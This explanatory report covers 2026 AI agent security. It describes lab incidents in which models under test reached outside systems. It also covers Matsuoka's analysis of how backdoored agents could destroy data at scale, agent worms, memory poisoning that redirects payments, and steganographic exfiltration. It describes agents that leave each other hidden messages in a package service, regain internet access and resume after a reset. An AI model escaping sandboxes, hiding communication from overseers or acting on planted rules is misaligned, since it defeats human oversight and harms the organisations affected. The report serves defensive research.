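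These were among several incidents in 2026 in which Anthropic and OpenAI models under test reached real outside systems, including company and government websites. The incidents show that agents can cross boundaries their developers thought were in place, though they aren't evidence that the models contained hidden footholds.

### How the laboratories responded

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day its staff found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By September it had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

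On October 9, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the suspension will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic also moved some public evaluations offline and stopped others. When tested, its detection tools blocked all the incidents it had already found, but this doesn't show how well they would handle a new kind. A complete internet cut-off doesn't depend on recognising such incidents.

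In August, OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company then added monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a faster way to stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identification number, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before producing output. After an order to stop a job, the software starts refusing that job's requests within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests. OpenAI put the check in this central software because researchers often change the code of individual jobs. An agent could still make several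 tool calls in 35 seconds, and stopping it doesn't undo them.

OpenAI published its wider rules on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

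The rules are looser once employees start using a model, and employees can give it wider access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's training, system safeguards and live monitoring. A foothold that had no means of contacting anyone during training might therefore gain one later.

### Use in deployed agents

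The laboratories' new limits on internet access mainly cover training and internal tests, and many products need the internet to be useful. It is unclear how many deployed agents have comparable protection. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief attributes several of these practices to "some developers" but gives no usage figures.

The evidence is uneven. Codex has a built-in sandbox. OpenClaw has one too, but few users seem to turn it on. Willison points out that designs like CaMeL don't help people who connect tools to an agent themselves. Many products ask the user to approve risky actions, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that users who approve these requests without checking them may only appear to oversee the agent.

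## Can a compromise be stopped without being found?

None of the methods described so far finds every foothold, so defenders need to know how much harm they can prevent from the ones they miss. Matsuoka answers this for an extreme case, in which many agents contain the same hidden rule and destroy data at about the same time. He calls it "Order 66", after the *Star Wars* command that turns soldiers with hidden implants against their commanders. He argues that such destruction requires several conditions at once, and that a defender can remove some of them from outside the agent.

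### Six conditions and three routes

In the earlier company example, copies of one agent share a memory containing a rule to delete every backup they can reach when a certain email arrives. The company loses its data for good only if six conditions hold.

| Condition | In the example | How a defender could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted rule (*I*) | The shared memory contains the instruction to delete | Find the rule and erase it |
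| Dormancy (*D*) | The rule survives unnoticed until the email arrives | Reset the memory first, from a copy without the rule |
| Trigger (*T*) | The email activates the rule | Recognise and block the email |
| Authority (*A*) | Some copies of the agent have permission to delete | Have a tool broker refuse bulk deletion |
| Reachable target (*W*) | That permission covers the backups | Make the backups read-only for agents |
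| Failed recovery (*U*) | The company can't contain the damage and restore the data | Keep a copy offline |

Removing the first three conditions depends on recognising the rule or its trigger, or on having a copy known to be clean, but removing the last three does not. For example, a tool broker can refuse bulk deletion without any information about why the agent proposed it. Recovery is a weaker protection than the other two because it doesn't prevent the first deletions, but only stops them from growing into a lasting loss across the company.

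For large-scale damage, the rule must also reach many agents. Matsuoka describes three routes:

- **Common distribution.** A popular model, adapter or skill already contains the rule ($R_I$), and someone later delivers the trigger widely ($R_T$).
- **Later seeding.** Clean agents acquire the rule after installation, for example from shared memory ($R_S$), and the trigger again has to reach them ($R_T$).
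- **Spread between peers.** Compromised agents pass the rule or its trigger to others ($R_P$), as AgentWorm and Morris-II did in laboratory tests.

In one line, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", large-scale destruction requires

$$
I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U\wedge\bigl[(R_I\wedge R_T)\vee(R_S\wedge R_T)\vee R_P\bigr]
$$

### The smallest sets of controls

A set of controls is sufficient if it makes this expression false. It is minimal if dropping any one control would reopen a route.

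All three routes need all six conditions, so removing any one condition is enough. A defender who can't be sure of removing one has to close the routes instead. Beyond the six conditions, spread between peers needs only $R_P$, so the defender must block $R_P$. The other two routes both need wide delivery of the trigger, so the defender must also block either that delivery ($R_T$) or both ways in which the rule arrives ($R_I$ and $R_S$). The minimal sets to remove or block are therefore the six single conditions, the pair $\{R_T, R_P\}$ and the triple $\{R_I, R_S, R_P\}$.

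The table applies this to some common defences, on the generous assumption that each works perfectly.

| Defence | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| Scan every released model and plugin | Later seeding, spread between peers |
| Filter triggers out of incoming email and web pages | Spread between peers |
| Do both of these | Spread between peers |
| Isolate agents from one another | Common distribution, later seeding |
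| Filter triggers and isolate agents | None |
| Scan releases, control all writes to memory and settings, and isolate agents | None |
| Refuse all bulk deletion outside the model | None |

A scan of a new model can't detect a note that the agent will save next month. A prompt filter may stop an attacker's mass email, but a compromised agent can still pass the attack to its peers through a channel the filter doesn't cover. Scanners and filters also miss some attacks that they should catch.

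The pair $\{R_T, R_P\}$ is also weak against a trigger that is a date, as in SilentCall, because the date reaches every agent at once with no message to block. Controls on authority, targets and recovery don't have this problem. They would also still work if someone discovered a fourth route, since every route ends with an agent that needs permission to act on a target.

### Four deployments

Matsuoka applies the conditions to four invented deployments.

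| Deployment | Assumed controls | Routes still open | Worst remaining result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model on a local machine | No tools, credentials, network access or lasting memory | None | Misleading text, or a secret that a user passes on |
| Isolated agent with tools | Sandboxed files, fixed startup instructions, no network or messages to peers, a snapshot to restore | None to other agents | Loss of the files in the sandbox until the owner restores them |
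| Networked agents with shared memory | Almost none: broad permissions, editable plugins, common credentials, no separate backups | All three | Destruction across the company, then reinfection after repair |
| Hardened networked agents | Signed releases, checks on memory writes, restricted messages, narrow permissions, backups and logs that agents can't alter | None | Separate failures that don't spread |

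A backdoor in the chat model could still activate, but it would have no authority over any files.

In the hardened deployment, at least two outside controls block each route, so one failure doesn't immediately expose the company. But this result assumes that the controls work. Matsuoka did not build any of these systems or have anyone attack them.

### How two groups can sustain an infection together

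Isolating agents completely is often impractical, so a defender may want to know how much contact is safe. Matsuoka uses a calculation from epidemiology. He divides a company's agents into a networked group, which can write to shared memory and send messages, and a more isolated group, which still reads some of the first group's output. He invented the values below to illustrate the method.

$$
B=\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.40\\0.55&0.45\end{pmatrix}
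$$

Each row gives the average number of agents that one compromised agent infects before someone removes it. A networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

An infection confined to either group would die out, because each compromised agent would infect fewer than one other in its own group. But the networked agents also infect isolated ones, which infect networked agents in turn. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix, ρ, is the factor by which new infections eventually grow from one generation to the next:

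$$
\rho(B)=\frac{(a+d)+\sqrt{(a-d)^2+4bc}}{2}=\frac{1.20+\sqrt{0.97}}{2}\approx1.092
$$

Early infections therefore grow by about 9% per generation. With stronger controls, Matsuoka changes the rows to 0.35, 0.08 and 0.10, 0.12, which lowers ρ to 0.381. Starting from 100 compromised networked agents, the matrices give these numbers of new infections:

| Generation | Original values | Same values, no contact between groups | With stronger controls |
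|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75 | 43 |
| 2 | 126 | 56 | 17 |
| 3 | 138 | 42 | 6 |

When *a* and *d* are both below 1, the infection grows if

$$
bc>(1-a)(1-d)
$$

In the original matrix, the left side is 0.220 and the right side is 0.1375. Reducing *b* alone from 0.40 to just under 0.25 would be enough. The defender could do this, for example, by quarantining more of the files that isolated agents receive from networked ones.

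Each value in the matrix is the product of five factors: how often the agents are in contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that the hostile material arrives, works and persists. Halving the active time in both groups would halve every value and lower ρ to about 0.546. Faster removal can therefore stop an infection even if the agents are no harder to fool.

The calculation describes only the early stage, when most agents are still clean. It also assumes that compromised agents act independently, but copies of the same model may all fail for the same reason. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a similar matrix, warns that shared causes of failure can shift the threshold and that each deployment needs its own estimate. The matrix also leaves out compromises that reach all agents from a common source, so a value of 0.381 doesn't mean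 the agents are safe from a backdoor that every one of them received with its model.

### Spread without messages

Blocking messages between agents may not stop an infection. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not contact one another, but whose users exchanged ordinary documents. An assistant that read a hostile document could store the document's instructions and later include them in a document it wrote for its user. When the user shared that document, it could infect the recipient's assistant.

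In simulations with 30 assistants and three hostile documents at the start, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running two other models. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. But 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One document was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after it appeared. Resetting an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end the outbreak, because the assistant may read another infected document the next day.

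Isolating agents requires controlling the files their users share, which is much harder than turning off a messaging tool. Network limits would still help. In the main version of the attack, assistants sent each new document to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the hostile text. A list of approved destinations would block that server. The assistants would then have to reproduce the text from memory, and it degrades as they summarise and reword it.

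The simulations don't show how quickly such an attack would spread in a real company. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to produce a working attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, though an attacker would need to do that work only once.

### Recovery cannot undo theft

Restoring deleted files from an offline backup doesn't make stolen copies secret again. Matsuoka's conditions for a leak, described earlier with EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, don't include failed recovery, so a leak can happen even when recovery works. A defender has to prevent theft by keeping secrets away from the agent or by blocking every channel it could use to send them out.

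The second option is difficult if the agent writes text for outsiders. In the TrojanStego experiment, described by Matsuoka, researchers fine-tuned models to hide 32-bit secrets in normal-looking text. The intended recipient could recover the secrets with 87% accuracy, or more than 97% after combining three outputs. Because 32 bits hold only about four characters, stealing a long document would be slow, but four texts could carry a 128-bit encryption key. The owner can limit the damage by replacing a stolen key, but has no such remedy for a customer's stolen medical history.

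The separate sessions described earlier make it unnecessary to inspect every sentence, but an assistant that must discuss a customer's private details with that customer needs both the details and an outgoing channel.

### Barriers with gaps

Matsuoka's argument depends on complete mediation, meaning every action has to pass through the outside control. If an agent has a second way to delete files, a broker that checks only the first offers little protection.

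The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how such a gap can appear. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the models' training environments had no internet access but could reach an internal service for downloading software packages. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another there. They also found a way to make the service send internet requests for them.

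After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. The staff leading the response did not know how important the messages were. By July 8, agents had regained internet access through the rebuilt service and were exchanging messages again, this time in directory names. Nobody had planted a rule in these models, but the episode shows that a reset can erase what agents have written without stopping them from writing it again.

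The barrier was incomplete, so the incident doesn't contradict Matsuoka's logic. But it does show how much a complete barrier has to cover. A service that both the agents and the internet can reach is part of the barrier, even if its operators think of it as a convenience for installing software.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, also assume complete mediation in their proof that a defence stops persistent worms. They point out that an agent system may have infinitely many dangerous sequences of actions, so designers can't list them all in advance. Even with a full list, finding the least disruptive set of controls is computationally hard. Matsuoka's minimal sets are easy to derive because he groups all these sequences into three routes, but a defender still has to find every tool, connector and background process that belongs to each route.

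### Payments the agent is allowed to make

Bulk deletion is easy to block with outside controls because few agents need it. Payments are harder because an assistant that pays invoices must be able to send money. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) demonstrated the problem on a cryptocurrency test network. The researchers planted an instruction in an agent's memory to replace the recipient of every transfer. When a user then requested a valid transfer to one address, the agent sent it to the attacker's address instead.

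Permissions alone can't distinguish the two payments, because the agent uses the same tool for both. Zha and Wang found the same limitation when they tested a worm under different permissions. Blocking messaging stopped the worm from spreading but not from persisting, and blocking file writing did the opposite. Only the minimal permissions stopped both, but they also stopped the agent from doing its normal work.

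Their alternative tracks where text came from, like the provenance systems described earlier, and stops an agent from loading files derived from outside material while it can still take high-risk actions. It blocked all the attacks they demonstrated on one agent framework, but they have not yet published detailed measurements.

For payments, the control can also check the details of each transfer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes comparing the recipient and amount with limits that the owner registered in advance. It describes two real losses that such limits might have covered:

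- An attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code and asked the chatbot Grok to decode it. Grok passed the instruction to a bot with access to a crypto wallet, which sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000.
- An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. The stranger had asked for about $320. The reported cause was an error, not an attack.

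The same limits apply whatever led the agent to make the payment. A tool broker could enforce them before any money moves. The limits don't stop a false payment to an approved recipient if the amount is below the limit, such as a second payment of the same invoice.

The registered limits must also stay outside the agent's memory. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a web page leads an agent to store a note that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. If the agent follows that note in later sessions, its memory has changed what it may do, and the limits on its authority are no longer an independent control.

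An agent's memory can acquire false permissions even during routine updates. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) found that models writing memories sometimes mistook a restatement for a new permission or failed to record a change. With these false permissions in memory, agents took an unauthorised action in 99.0% of trials. With exactly correct memories in their place, agents did so in 1 of 390 trials. The researchers conclude that a safeguard has to correct the memory itself. Checking each action against the owner's original permissions would probably stop most of these actions too, but the agent would keep proposing them.

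*MemSecBench* (2026) supports an outside check at the moment of action. One failure it defines is an agent using a remembered detail as a recipient or command without enough checking. It also includes repairs that leave the malicious meaning in memory, so an owner who thinks a note is gone may still need the outside check.

With an outside control, the defender doesn't have to find the hidden rule, but someone still has to decide which actions are acceptable. There may be no list of right answers for an assistant that recommends suppliers, so a planted preference could influence the office manager for months without breaking any rule.

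### Evidence for each step and for the whole chain

Matsuoka's paper is an analysis and contains no new experiments. It uses other people's results to show that each step of the attack is possible, and grades the evidence for each step:

- **Level A:** researchers built and measured the attack under controlled conditions.
- **Level B:** an unmodified product or released model showed the relevant behaviour, without proof of malicious intent.
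- **Level C:** the mechanism caused a confirmed real-world compromise, or investigators verified a malicious product.
- **Level D:** the claim is a hypothesis.

His main rule is that grades for separate steps can't be combined into a grade for the whole chain. Even if every step has Level C evidence, the full attack reaches Level C only when one real incident includes all the steps and investigators can establish what caused each. Multiplying the success rates from separate studies doesn't give a valid estimate of the risk either, because the studies used different systems and one step may change the chances of the next.

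Several real incidents resembled parts of the chain. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through 796 software packages in November 2025, could erase a user's home directory if its attempts to spread and steal data failed. The worm was ordinary program code and didn't need a model. In an Anthropic evaluation, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour online, and then used credentials it had stolen from one of them. That attack involved a model and a public distribution channel, but no dormant rule. In sources up to August 5, 2026, Matsuoka found no incident in which a hidden rule activated across many agents and destroyed data on a large scale.

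OpenClaw's sandbox, CaMeL and Progent were tested on separate systems, so the results don't show that a company could combine such defences without leaving a gap between them.

Matsuoka says an attack would refute his claim if it caused the large-scale damage while all the outside controls were complete and correctly enforced. This standard is hard to apply after an incident, because a defender of the theory could always blame an incomplete control. He also proposes a more useful test, in which researchers make one barrier absolute, for example by removing all outgoing connections, and then have capable models try to regain the missing ability by combining their remaining tools. Researchers could use a similar closed system to measure the values in the spread matrix, reporting contact, delivery, success, persistence and removal time separately.
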